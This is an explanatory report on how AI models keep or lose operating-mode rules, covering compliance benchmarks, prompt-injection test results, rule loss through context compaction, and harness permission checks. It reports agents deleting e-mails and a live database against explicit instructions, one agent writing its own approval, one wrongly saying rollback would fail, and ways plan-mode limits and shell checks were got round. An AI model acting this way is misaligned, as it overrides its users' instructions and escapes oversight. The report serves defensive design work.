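McCauley and colleagues wrote each system rule at up to three levels of strictness. At the first level, they stated the rule. At the second, they also closed loopholes, such as spelling a banned word in code, and told the model to ignore attempts to override the rule. On 99 scenarios tested at every level, average compliance rose from 78.3% at the first level to 93.2% at the second.

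At the third level, which adds a scripted refusal for the model to give, compliance fell to 85.0%, probably because a model that avoids the banned word but declines in its own words fails. The lower average therefore doesn't show that models broke the original rule more often. DeepSeek V3.1 fell from 88.6% to 41.1%, while Qwen 3 235B-A22B rose from 70.6% to 82.0%. The drop in the average suggests leaving a script out of a mode instruction unless the exact words matter.

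The gain at the second level is some evidence against the elaboration paradox, Cheng and Song's prediction that longer rules make isolation worse. The evidence is indirect because the benchmark counts broken rules and would miss a subtle influence on tone. The gain also seems to conflict with Anthropic's advice not to tell Claude to ignore the user, since Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 86.8% to 98.8% with wording that roughly tells it to do so. However, that advice concerns system messages partway through a conversation, and the benchmark's rules come at the start.

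Warnings about tool results helped less evenly across models. With no warning, models resisted 63.4% of conflicting instructions in tool results, compared with 69.3% after a brief warning and 76.2% after a detailed one. Grok 4.20 with reasoning and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite both resisted about 31% without a warning, but with the detailed warning Grok reached 88.9% and Nova only 35.2%. A company therefore has to test its wording on the model it uses, and again when it changes models.

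### Results on newer models

Models released later in 2026 do even better. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, where the user tries to override higher-ranking instructions, and 3.77% of indirect ones, where the instruction arrives in outside content. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, failed on 0.01% and 0.21%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI considers the direct test saturated, meaning it no longer separates good models from better ones.

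In a harder, outside test, the security company Gray Swan tried 1,810 selected attacks on GPT-6 Astra with safeguards on. It estimated that 8.5% would succeed at least once in 15 attempts, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In June, Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 had achieved the best result up to then on a Gray Swan benchmark.

OpenAI's workplace tests are closer to an operating mode because they combine a written rule with the kind of confusion that arises in everyday work. The model uses e-mail, project-management and sales software, with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking files, and it always has a safe way to finish the task. A confirmation policy in its instructions lists the actions that need the user's approval first, such as purchases and certain messages. The policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unintended outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%. GPT-6 Astra's rate started much lower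 and fell only slightly, from 3.4% to 3.0%. With the policy in place, Astra still made unauthorized transactions in 4.3% of the relevant tests.

The results probably differ, at 99.99% and a failure rate of 3%, because the tests require different things of the model. An attempt to override a rule is fairly easy to recognise once a model has trained on many examples. In the workplace tests, the model has to notice, unprompted, that an ordinary step would break the rule. Most steps in the manager's afternoon would be of this kind.

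### From one turn to a whole session

A rate per turn can look reassuring and still mean frequent failures over a working day. If a model keeps to its mode with probability p at each turn, and the turns are independent, the chance that it gets through n turns without a breach is pⁿ:

| Compliance per turn | 10 turns | 50 turns | 200 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93.2% | 49% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 98% | 82% | 36% | 2% |
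| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% |

To have a 99% chance of completing 50 turns without a breach, a model needs to comply on about 99.98% of turns, which allows roughly one breach in 5,000.

The benchmark rates apply only to turns that contain a conflict. If the manager's requests conflict with the mode five times in an afternoon, the exponent is 5, not 50, and 98% compliance gives a 90% chance of a session with no breaches. Breaches of a rule about information are harder to count because they can happen without a conflicting request.

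Failures are also probably not independent, since they tend to cluster. VentureBeat reported that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and after 200 attempts the figure was 78.6%. If the attempts were independent, the success rate would have passed 78.6% after eight attempts and been nearly 100% long before the 200th. Presumably some attacks nearly always work in a given situation and others almost never do, so repeating a failed one adds little.

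Clustering of failures in some sessions makes clean sessions more common than the table suggests. If half of all sessions involve requests the model always handles correctly, and the model complies on 96% of turns in the other half, average compliance is still 98%. But 56% of 50-turn sessions would be clean, compared with 36% if every session had the same rate.

Other effects work in the opposite direction. Every scenario in McCauley and colleagues' benchmark has a single user turn, so their figures describe a model that has only just received its instructions. They chose this design to keep the comparisons controlled, and note that earlier tool results and stored information could cause failures that a single turn doesn't reveal. If compliance began at 98% and fell steadily to 90% by the fiftieth turn, the chance of completing all fifty turns without a violation would be about 4%. A user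 who gets a refusal may also rephrase the request until it works, as the paid attackers did. And once the assistant has broken a rule, its reply stays in the context window, where the model may treat it as an example to follow.

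## What happens to a mode instruction in a long conversation?

A mode instruction can weaken or drop out of the context even when nothing in the conversation contradicts it. How much it weakens varies widely between models and rules. Researchers have documented dropped instructions more thoroughly than weakened ones, and a harness can prevent most drops with little overhead.

### Prohibitions and requirements over 25 turns

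In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) ran 4,416 trials on 12 models. In each trial, a model helped debug a web application in a scripted conversation. At turn 2, the user told it to read a policy file and acknowledge the eight rules in it. Three required something, such as an incident number in every reply, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points. The user then asked routine questions and told the model to carry on. At turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, the user asked for a detailed report on the incident, and a program checked the report against each rule.

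No message asked the model to break a rule. Even so, in the worst case, Mistral Large 3, 73% of the reports at turn 5 obeyed the ban on bullet points, but only 33% did so by turn 16 and 20% by turn 25. These are the model's results for all eight rules, with 30 trials at each length:

| Rule | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 13 | Turn 16 | Turn 20 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bullet points | 73% | 53% | 37% | 33% | 27% | 20% |
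| No code blocks | 100% | 93% | 73% | 77% | 80% | 53% |
| No headers | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 97% | 87% |
| No first person | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Never "however" | 100% | 90% | 97% | 97% | 93% | 100% |
| Include the incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| End with an audit tag | 100% | 100% | 97% | 93% | 97% | 100% |

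The requirements held, but so did most of the prohibitions. Most prohibitions also held for Qwen 3.5, where compliance with the ban on bullet points fell from 60% to 10% but compliance with the other four bans stayed at 90% or above. Qwen also left out the required audit tag in more than half of its reports from turn 5 onwards. The contrast in the paper's title is therefore too simple. A better predictor may be how strongly a model is inclined to do the forbidden thing. Models readily use bullet points in a long report, for example, but can easily avoid the word "however". Similarly, Rana found that a model used forbidden words far more often when they were the natural answer.

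Some models' compliance did not decline over the conversation. Gemma 4 31B used bullet points in two of 363 trials and followed every other rule. Gamage does not know why, but suggests the cause may be its training or a server that silently re-inserts the instructions. For eight of the models, the records show only whether the model broke any rule in a trial. GPT-4.1 broke at least one rule in 10% of trials at turn 5 and 3% at turn 25, with no clear trend in between. GPT-4o-mini did so in every trial from the start.

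### Why an instruction weakens

Gamage attributes the decline to the policy file's shrinking share of the model's attention, since the file stays at turn 2 while the text after it grows. If every token had the same attention score, a 200-token rule would get about 8% of the attention in a context of 2,600 tokens, roughly the average length at turn 5. It would get 0.6% in a context of 35,000 tokens, about the longest in the experiment. Gamage could not observe the attention weights because commercial models do not expose them.

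Two more sets of trials tested whether length alone causes the failures. In one, the harness added descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens in total. In the other, which covered only Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, it added 20 descriptions of similar length about neutral monitoring data. The cloud tools raised the failure rate of both models. The neutral text produced 38% of that increase in Gemini and none of it in Llama. If length alone weakened the rules, any 10,000 tokens should have had about the same effect. Text that resembles the current task seems to do more harm, perhaps because it gets higher scores and so competes more strongly with the rule. Neither model is among the four with results for each rule, so we can't use these trials to explain what happened to Mistral's bullet points.

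Another possible explanation is that the model copies its own earlier replies. Each reply that includes the incident number is an example to copy at the next turn. Obeying a ban on bullet points leaves no such example, but a single slip puts bullet points into the context for all later replies to copy. Gamage thinks attention is the main cause but leaves open how much the examples contribute. One way to test this would be to give a model a long history of flawless replies and then ask for the report.

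Other experiments show that models do copy their own earlier replies. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examined agents in games, web shopping and similar tasks. When a model wrote the tenth token of a new reply, for example, it attended unusually strongly to the tokens around the tenth position in its earlier replies. As the conversation grew, the model attended more to its earlier replies and less to the system prompt. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) reports that a new reply resembles the previous one just as closely when the history is poor as when it is good, so models copy their mistakes too.

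Copying earlier replies is a particular problem when the mode changes. If a programming assistant has edited files for 20 turns and the user then switches it to planning, the context contains one instruction not to edit and 20 examples of editing. Similarly, the manager's assistant spends the morning writing frank accounts of a personnel case and has to write in a completely different way in the afternoon. The same instruction would probably work better at the start of a conversation, where there are no earlier replies to copy.

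### How far the result applies to modes

Modes consist largely of prohibitions, such as not sending anything outside the company, not using the personnel files and not changing any code. A developer might try to turn these into requirements, for instance by having the model begin each reply with "Announcements mode". The results for Mistral suggest that the label would last. At turn 13, all of its reports contained the incident number, but 63% also contained forbidden bullet points. A manager who saw the label on every press release could wrongly conclude that the model was still following the rest of the mode's instructions.

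Requirements can weaken too. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, ran 1,650 sessions of the programming assistant Claude Code, most of them with an instruction to put a short marker at the top of every function it wrote. The odds of compliance fell by about 5.6% with each further function in a session. At that rate, compliance that started at 95% would fall to about 89% after 15 more functions. The actual decline was less regular, with much of it in the first three or four functions and no detectable decline in one of the three longer tasks. McMillan had not planned to test for this pattern and noticed it while analysing the data. Neither the length of the instruction file, from 25 to 500 lines, nor the position of the instruction in it made a detectable difference to compliance.

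*DIAL* (2026) reports a steeper loss. A model fine-tuned to include a requested concept in its replies stopped including it from the second turn onward when the request appeared only in the first turn.

Gamage's rules all concern formatting, and whether confidentiality rules weaken at the same rate is unknown. The rules also reached the model in a file, which has less authority than a system message. An experiment in *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a real mode. It used six rules about conduct, such as drafting e-mails without sending them and leaving a confidential folder unopened. The researchers placed a rule near the start of a history of about 100,000 tokens, then made a request that tested it. The open model gpt-oss-120b complied in 73.4% of the cases that a judge could decide, compared with 27.8% when there was no rule. When the researchers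 replaced the history with a summary and put the rule directly after it, the model complied in 99.7%. The model could therefore follow these rules, but it did so much less reliably when about 100,000 tokens separated the rule from the request.

The decline may not continue indefinitely. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Kenneth Li and colleagues that models drift significantly from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. *Drift No More?* (2025) treats drift as a random process that stays within bounds rather than a steady decay. Both could be right if compliance falls early and then levels off. That might be good enough for a tutor, but a confidentiality rule followed only 90% of the time would still fail regularly.

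### How compaction removes an instruction

A weakened instruction is at least still in the context window. Compaction can remove it altogether. Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, describe how programming assistants such as Codex do it:

1. The harness sets a limit somewhat below the size of the context window and keeps track of how many tokens the conversation uses.
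2. When the conversation passes the limit, the harness sends the whole history to a model with a fixed prompt that asks for a summary.
3. The summary takes the place of the history. The harness may keep the full transcript on disk, but the model no longer receives it.
4. Work continues, and new messages accumulate after the summary.
5. At the next compaction, the harness summarises the old summary together with the newer messages. A rule that the old summary left out is gone unless someone has stated it again.

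Starting from the full transcript each time would avoid the last problem, but it is slow and expensive. For a session of 800,000 tokens and a summary of 100,000, Tirmazi and colleagues estimate $13 and about 26 minutes per request at the prices and speed of Claude Fable 5. Some harnesses trim tool results before they summarize. Claude Code shortens large ones, and OpenCode can delete old ones. Simpler schemes keep only the latest messages, so an instruction from the start of the conversation is among the first things they drop.

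A summary tends to omit standing rules because its purpose is to let the work continue. Anthropic's default prompt for compaction, which Wang and colleagues reproduce, asks for anything helpful, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc." A ban on sending e-mail to outsiders is none of these, and the task can proceed without it. The harness also produces the summary before the next request arrives, so the summarising model can't use that request to decide which rules to keep.

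A summary of the manager's morning conversation would probably include the complaint's allegations, since the case can't continue without them, but might omit the rule that restricts their use.

### Summer Yue's inbox

The best-known case involves Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment. In February 2026, she asked OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". It began deleting e-mails anyway. In posts that Willison (2026) reproduces, Yue writes that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, an incident database entry whose summary is machine-written, puts the loss at hundreds of e-mails.

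Yue blames compaction. The same request had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, during which the assistant "lost my original instruction". The screenshot she posted doesn't confirm this, because it shows the deletions but not the summary. It also shows her writing "Do not do that" at 6:01 pm and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03 pm while the commands continued. Compaction could explain why the deletions began, but not why they continued after those messages.

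Wang and colleagues recreated the situation with gpt-oss-120b, an inbox of 460 e-mails and the compaction prompt that OpenClaw uses. The user asked for suggestions and told the agent not to act until instructed. The harness compacted the conversation when it passed 100,000 tokens, and a scripted user then wrote "Keep going" or a similar phrase. The researchers took 20 runs up to compaction and continued each one five times, with a different phrase each time, which gave 100 sessions.

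The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards it deleted e-mails without approval in 30 of the 100 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left the instruction out. When the scripted user repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted e-mails in 13 sessions. In one of them it wrote something resembling an approval itself and acted on it. In another it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time. Since the 100 sessions come from only 20 summaries, the true rates could be quite different, but the experiment shows that Yue's explanation is plausible.

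### Is the missing rule really the cause?

A model might break a rule after compaction for some other reason, such as confusion about the task. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, designed an experiment to check for this. Each episode began with a rule, such as a ban on e-mailing people outside the company, continued with ordinary work, and ended with a request that would break the rule. A program then checked whether the model's final tool call broke it. The main experiment had 1,323 episodes with seven models.

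No model broke a rule when the full history was in view. After one compaction, the models broke rules in 30% of episodes on average, with rates ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Models that were never given a rule did what it would have prohibited in 47% of episodes, so a single compaction removed almost two thirds of the rules' effect.

Chen then had a language model judge whether each summary still contained the rule. The models broke the rule in none of the 90 episodes where the summary kept it, and in 38% of the 315 where it was missing. These counts cover five of the models and include episodes with hostile text meant to influence the summary, but a smaller check on compaction alone gave nearly the same result, 0% and 40%. In a further test, GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of episodes when the summary omitted it, and in none after Chen put it back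 into the same summary.

The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the model that acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of episodes when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's rate fell from 93% with its own summaries to 13% with GLM-5.1's. A company that uses a cheaper model to write the summaries therefore has to test that model as well.

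The kind of rule also made a large difference. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for company policies, such as a spending limit or a ban on outside e-mail, but by only 6 for rules against actions that models tend to refuse anyway, such as disclosing a customer's social security number. Most operating-mode rules are like company policies. Nothing in a model's training would stop it from e-mailing notes to a recruiter once the rule is gone.

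Chen's summaries had a tight word limit, which makes them more likely to lose the rule. When the limit fell from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule dropped from 88% to 23%. Repeated compaction also makes losses more likely, and the violation rate reached 78% after four rounds. The 30% figure therefore depends on the settings and does not predict the rate in any particular product.

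### What happens in longer and more realistic work

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied stronger models on tasks that take hours. In one benchmark, an agent had to rebuild an existing program under three rules: do not copy the original, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the summary was missing about one of the three rules after the first compaction, about two after the tenth, and 2.65 after the thirtieth. The summarising prompt included an explicit request for constraints that should persist.

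The number of rules missing from the summaries varied widely by model. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 of the three rules per summary and never omitted all three. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73, and 80% of its summaries contained none of the rules.

These losses would be hard to notice from the agents' results. Salle and colleagues varied the compaction threshold between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. GPT-5.4's conversation was compacted about 15 times per run at the lowest setting and about twice at the highest. Scores barely changed for GPT-5.4 or for Claude Opus 4.6, the other model with a context window of about a million tokens. After each compaction, the agents could reread their files and resume the task, but the rules had existed only in the conversation. Some agents did cheat, but in these runs they began before the first compaction, so the loss of the rules cannot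 have started it.

The researchers also looked at 44 real sessions between programmers and an assistant, with 269 instructions still in force at compaction. The summaries kept 81% of them. They lost 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. Mode instructions mostly belong to the last two groups.

Wang and colleagues found a much lower rate, with the methods they tested keeping only 17% of the rules on average. However, they placed each rule at the start of a history of about 100,000 tokens, used mostly small open models and ended up with summaries of a few hundred tokens. Some of the histories were many separate chats on similar topics joined together. GPT-5.4-mini kept between 6.7% and 98% of the rules, depending on the kind of conversation and the summary prompt. Developers can't take a general rate from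 either study, so they have to read the summaries their own harness produces.

### How to keep the rule in the context

The simplest remedy is to put the rule where the harness does not compact it. Chen delivered the same company policies to three models in four ways and measured how much compaction increased violations:

| Where the rule was | Increase in violations |
|---|---|
| System message that the harness preserves | 0 points |
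| Tool result | 33 points |
| Memory entry | 45 points |
| User's message | 50 points |

This works well for a mode that lasts the whole conversation. If the mode changes partway through, the harness has to rewrite the opening system message or add a new one. A message added later is part of the history, so the developer should check that compaction leaves it intact too.

Pinning achieves the same for rules that arrive in other ways. The harness stores the rule outside the history and reinserts it verbatim after every compaction. In Chen's main experiment, this brought violations back to 0% in all seven models and used about 47 tokens. Pinning didn't make the models overcautious. In a separate test, they carried out 99% of the permitted actions with a pinned rule, compared with 90% when the rule was in the full, uncompacted history.

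Pinning works only if the harness can identify and quote the rule. That is easy for a fixed mode instruction, but users also set rules in passing, as Yue did. For these, Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and add any lasting rule to a separate list, which the harness attached to the summary after compaction. The list contained 90–95% of the rules, depending on the kind of conversation, and the main model then complied with the rules in 93–96% of tests. Reading all the user messages in a history of 100,000 tokens took at most 13 seconds. The small model reads only user messages, so it would miss a rule in a policy file.

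Asking the summarising model to preserve every rule helps much less. In ordinary chats, this raised the share of rules kept from 1.3% to 24.8% with one model and from 3.3% to 37.6% with another. When users worded rules more firmly, with phrases such as "This is an important constraint", the summaries kept somewhat more of them but still left most out.

Repeating an instruction can help against both weakening and compaction. Gamage recommends restating prohibitions at least every 7 turns for Qwen 3.5 and every 10 for Mistral Large 3. These intervals are based on when compliance with the ban on bullet points fell to 50%, which is far too low for a rule that matters. With descriptions of cloud tools in the context, Qwen's compliance had already fallen to 10% by turn 5. A company would need a much stricter threshold and would have to load its own tools when measuring compliance. Wang and colleagues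 found that stating a rule up to ten times made it considerably more likely to survive compaction, but the benefit levelled off by about 30. Rules stated recently also survived more often. In one set of histories, the summaries kept 36% of rules from the first user message and 80% of those from the last.

A harness also needs a plan for when the rules do not fit in the context window. *Ghost in the Context* (2026) proposes that every applicable rule must reach the model in a form that permits nothing the original forbids and refers to the same people, objects and conditions. If there is no room for that, the harness should stop rather than shorten or drop a rule. For the manager's assistant, "be careful with e-mail" would not be an acceptable summary of "do not send anything outside the company".

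### What these remedies leave unsolved

A model can break a rule even when the rule is in its context. In the inbox experiment, the agent deleted e-mails in 13 of 100 sessions right after the user had repeated the instruction, and its delete tool ran without any check. Pinning a rule also doesn't protect it from later text that contradicts it. In Chen's tests, a fake update from the operator led models to break pinned rules in 17% of cases, and in 10% when the pinned text warned against such messages. Anyone who can insert text into a document or a tool result can also try to make the summary omit a rule.

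When the mode changes, the harness also has to remove old rules. If it still pins "do not send anything outside the company" in the afternoon, the assistant may refuse to post the press release. The list that Wang and colleagues describe adds new rules and skips duplicates, but has no step for removing a rule when its mode ends. The harness therefore needs its own record of the current mode and the rules that belong to it.

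These remedies protect only the instruction, so a summary of the personnel files would still be in the assistant's context when it wrote the press release.

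## Can software enforce a mode inside a single conversation?

Software can enforce a mode's rules on action within a single conversation, but it can do little to enforce the rules on information. The harness can block particular calls with a permission check, or it can leave a tool out of the list it sends to the model, which is called tool filtering. Both methods work even if the model ignores its instructions. In McCauley and colleagues' benchmark, models that were given a full list of tools and told to use none of them complied only 53.2% of the time, whereas an empty list would have left them with no tools to call.

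### A refused edit, step by step

Anthropic's guide for developers who build on Claude Code sets out the order in which Claude Code runs its checks. Suppose a developer has a standing rule that allows edits, but their application runs the model in plan mode, and the model tries to correct a tax rate in a payroll file.

1. The model writes a call that names the edit tool, the file, the old text and the new text. The file on disk is still unchanged.
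2. The harness runs any hooks, small programs that the developer has written to inspect calls. A hook can refuse the call, but a hook's approval doesn't cancel the deny and ask rules that come next.
3. The harness compares the call with the deny rules. A match means refusal in every mode.
4. It compares the call with the ask rules. A match sends the call to the developer's approval function, which can put the question to the user.
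5. It applies the current mode. Plan mode sends the edit to the approval function, even though the standing rule would otherwise have allowed it.
6. The approval function, or the user it consults, declines.
7. The harness leaves the file alone and appends the refusal to the conversation as the result of the tool call. The model reads it at the next step and can put the correction into its plan instead.

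The harness stores the mode as a setting outside the conversation, so compaction can't remove it. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, asking Claude in the chat to change the mode has no effect. The mode also applies to sub-agents, so the model can't avoid it by delegating the edit. Step 6 is the weak point, because an approval function that accepts everything will accept edits in plan mode too.

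### What Claude Code's plan mode enforces

Published accounts of this plan mode contradict each other, partly because Anthropic has changed it and partly because it works differently in different sessions.

Anthropic added plan mode to Claude Code in June 2025. Sawers (2025), in *From vibe coding to vibe planning*, described it that July as limiting Claude Code to reading and research. Ronacher (2025), in *What Actually Is Claude Code’s Plan Mode?*, examined the implementation in December and could find no enforcement beyond recurring prompts reminding the model that it was in read-only mode. The tools for writing files were still available, and the model seemed to use the edit tool to write the plan, which Claude Code keeps in a file.

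The developer eyesofish reached the same conclusion in *Claude Code's plan mode is prompt engineering, not hard enforcement*, after finding no check specific to plan mode in the source code. When eyesofish told the model in plan mode to forget the ban on edits and add "Hello World!" to a file, it did so immediately. The post is undated but covers auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in 2026.

Both were probably using sessions with "bypass permissions" available, a setting that lets Claude Code skip its checks. Ronacher habitually gives the agent every permission. The menu of modes that eyesofish describes includes bypass, which appears there only if the user has enabled it, according to Anthropic's documentation. According to the documentation in September 2026, Claude Code did not enforce plan mode's blocks in sessions with bypass available, leaving only the instruction to plan without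 editing. In other sessions, even the ordinary approval prompt should have stopped the "Hello World!" edit until the user approved it.

Shell commands, which let the model run any program on the computer, were a separate gap. A bug had let the model run file-changing commands such as "touch" and "rm" in plan mode without asking the user. Ishikawa (2026), in *Claude Code v2.1.212 Major Updates*, reports that Anthropic fixed the bug in version 2.1.212, released on 16 July 2026. For the next few versions, Claude Code asked the user about every command outside a built-in read-only set, unless bypass was available.

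Anthropic's documentation from November 2026 distinguishes three cases:

| Session | File edit during planning | Shell command during planning |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive terminal session with bypass available | Runs | Runs, with a few exceptions such as deleting the home folder |
| Other session with auto mode available | Waits until the user approves the plan | A second model allows or blocks it |
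| Other session without auto mode | Waits until the user approves the plan | Runs if on the read-only list, otherwise needs approval |

Software therefore enforces plan mode today, except in the first case. That exception used to be broader, since the September documentation did not limit it to interactive terminal sessions. It still affects many people, as Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported in August that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. When a user switches from bypass mode to plan mode in a terminal, little more than an instruction enforces the change.

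### Taking the tools away

Continue, another coding assistant, launched a plan mode in July 2025 that limits which tools the model can use. According to Continue's *What is Plan mode?*, the model can read and search files, look at changes and fetch web pages, but it has no tool for editing files or running terminal commands. Even if a user persuaded the model to try an edit, the attempt would fail.

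Without a terminal, the model can't run the project's tests while it plans. Continue also leaves every MCP tool available in plan mode. These are tools from outside suppliers, connected through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. If one of them can change a database, the model can still use it to do so. Codex's sandbox has a similar gap.

Filtering whole tools is also too coarse when a mode needs only part of what a tool can do. In Claude Code, for example, the model uses the edit tool to write its plan. In *Better access management when agent in different mode*, Arya_Bhatt, a user of the code editor Cursor, reported persuading the model to write files in plan mode. The user proposed that the system let the model write only to plan files and keep all other files read-only until the mode changed.

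### The Replit code freeze

In July 2025, an agent from Replit, a company that builds and hosts applications with AI, deleted a live database during a code freeze. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out the product and documented what happened. According to Fortune (2025), the agent had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. It wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, then told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, but he was able to recover the data.

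The freeze seems to have existed only as an instruction. Sawers reports that Replit applications also used a single database for development and live data. The access the agent needed to build the application was therefore enough to destroy customers' records. Summer Yue's e-mails were exposed in the same way.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced separate databases for development and production, better rollback, and a planning-only mode. Tom's Hardware quotes him as saying the separation was meant "to prevent this categorically". The separate databases reached users within days, initially in beta, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. Plan mode followed, in Replit's release notes *September 5, 2025* (2025).

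The separate database offers stronger protection than the planning mode because it works even if nobody remembers to switch modes. According to Replit's documentation as of November 2026, the agent cannot modify the production database and reads it through a read-only copy. But if the agent deletes a column from the development database, that change can still reach production when the user publishes the application. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for approval, so the protection then depends on someone reading the warning.

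### Approval fatigue

People often approve such requests without much thought. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans it presented. Most prompts probably concern harmless commands, so the 97% alone isn't proof of carelessness.

A controlled study gives better evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on code in a test environment, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. At one point in each session, the text of a permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer at work and may have been less careful.

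Users also remove the checks. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. In its early days, plan mode prompted Ronacher for approval so often that he never really used it. If a company's strict mode prompts staff constantly, they may switch to a looser one.

### A second model as the judge

Auto mode replaces most of these prompts with a classifier, a second model that judges each action before it runs. Anthropic first offered it as an option and called it a "middle path" between approving every action and skipping all checks, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*. On 14 August 2026, it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. By November, it was the starting mode for terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan.

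The harness still checks fixed rules first. If none applies, it allows read-only actions and most edits in the project's folder, and sends everything else to the classifier. The classifier reads the user's messages, the project's instruction file and the main model's earlier tool calls, except simple lookups. It does not receive tool results, so an instruction hidden in a web page can't reach it directly. When the classifier blocks an action, the main model usually gets the fixed text "Blocked by classifier" and tries another approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

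In Anthropic's study, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw, and this rate did not fall as sessions got longer. It also stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, and the testers stopped six that it had allowed. It missed 12% of synthetic attacks from the safety company Apollo Research, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic notes that these attacks are more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so the miss rate in ordinary use may be quite different.

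In real use, among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. These figures are harder to interpret because users chose their own modes, so the two groups may also have differed in the work they were doing.

In another test, which Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attacks hidden in outside content succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. This is weaker evidence for the classifier than it seems, because attacks on the same models succeeded an average of only 0.09% of the time in bypass mode, which doesn't use the classifier. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex are more informative about the value of a second check. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Codex's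 own automatic review.

A deny rule gives the same result every time, but it can only match the form of a call. The classifier can take circumstances into account, so it can allow a push of code to the team's private repository and block the same push to a public one. However, it sometimes makes mistakes, and in the study it misjudged 11% of the dangerous commands.

The classifier can also lose an instruction, because it is a language model reading a transcript. If the user writes "don't push", it blocks pushes until the user lifts the ban. But it rereads the transcript for the ban at each check, so the ban can be lost when compaction removes that message. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for a "hard guarantee", and human review of high-stakes changes to production systems. An operating mode's fixed bans therefore belong in deny rules, and the classifier can judge actions that no rule anticipated.

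Automated checks can also block legitimate work. The classifier never receives the output of earlier commands, so it may block the deletion of a folder whose name appeared only there. Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the company's systems, and administrators can list the services they trust. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included at least one block, but Anthropic does not say how many of those were mistakes. In an unattended run, a mistaken block leaves that step undone.

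### Why shell commands are hard to check

A permission check is easy to write for a tool that does one thing, such as sending an e-mail. The shell can do almost anything, so the harness has to determine from the text of a command whether it will change something. The "sed" command, for instance, prints a modified copy of a file or overwrites the original, depending on one option.

There are many ways to write the same command, and Anthropic was still fixing gaps in its command checks throughout 2026. In April, it tightened the checks for commands with disguised options and for several commands joined together. In August, it fixed a flaw that allowed part of a command to be hidden from the check. In November, it began applying the same checks to "/bin/cp", the full name of the copying program, as to plain "cp".

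Reading commands more carefully can't solve the whole problem, because a command may start a script whose actions don't appear in the command itself. A deny rule for a folder stops Claude Code's file tools and recognised shell commands from writing there, but Anthropic warns that a script which opens the files itself can still write to them. To prevent that, the operating system has to block the write, as it does in a sandbox. Scripts also weaken allow rules. A user who allows every command that starts with "python" has in effect allowed anything a Python program can do.

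### Information that is already in view

Even a perfect permission check would not keep the complaint out of the manager's press release. Suppose announcements mode blocks e-mail and the personnel folder, and allows posting only to the drafts page of the website. In the afternoon, the harness refuses any attempt to open the complaint again, but the assistant read it in the morning and the text is still in the context window.

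The assistant then writes the press release as an ordinary reply to the manager. The reply isn't a tool call, so no permission check runs on it. When the manager asks the assistant to post the draft, the harness allows the call because the tool and the destination are both permitted.

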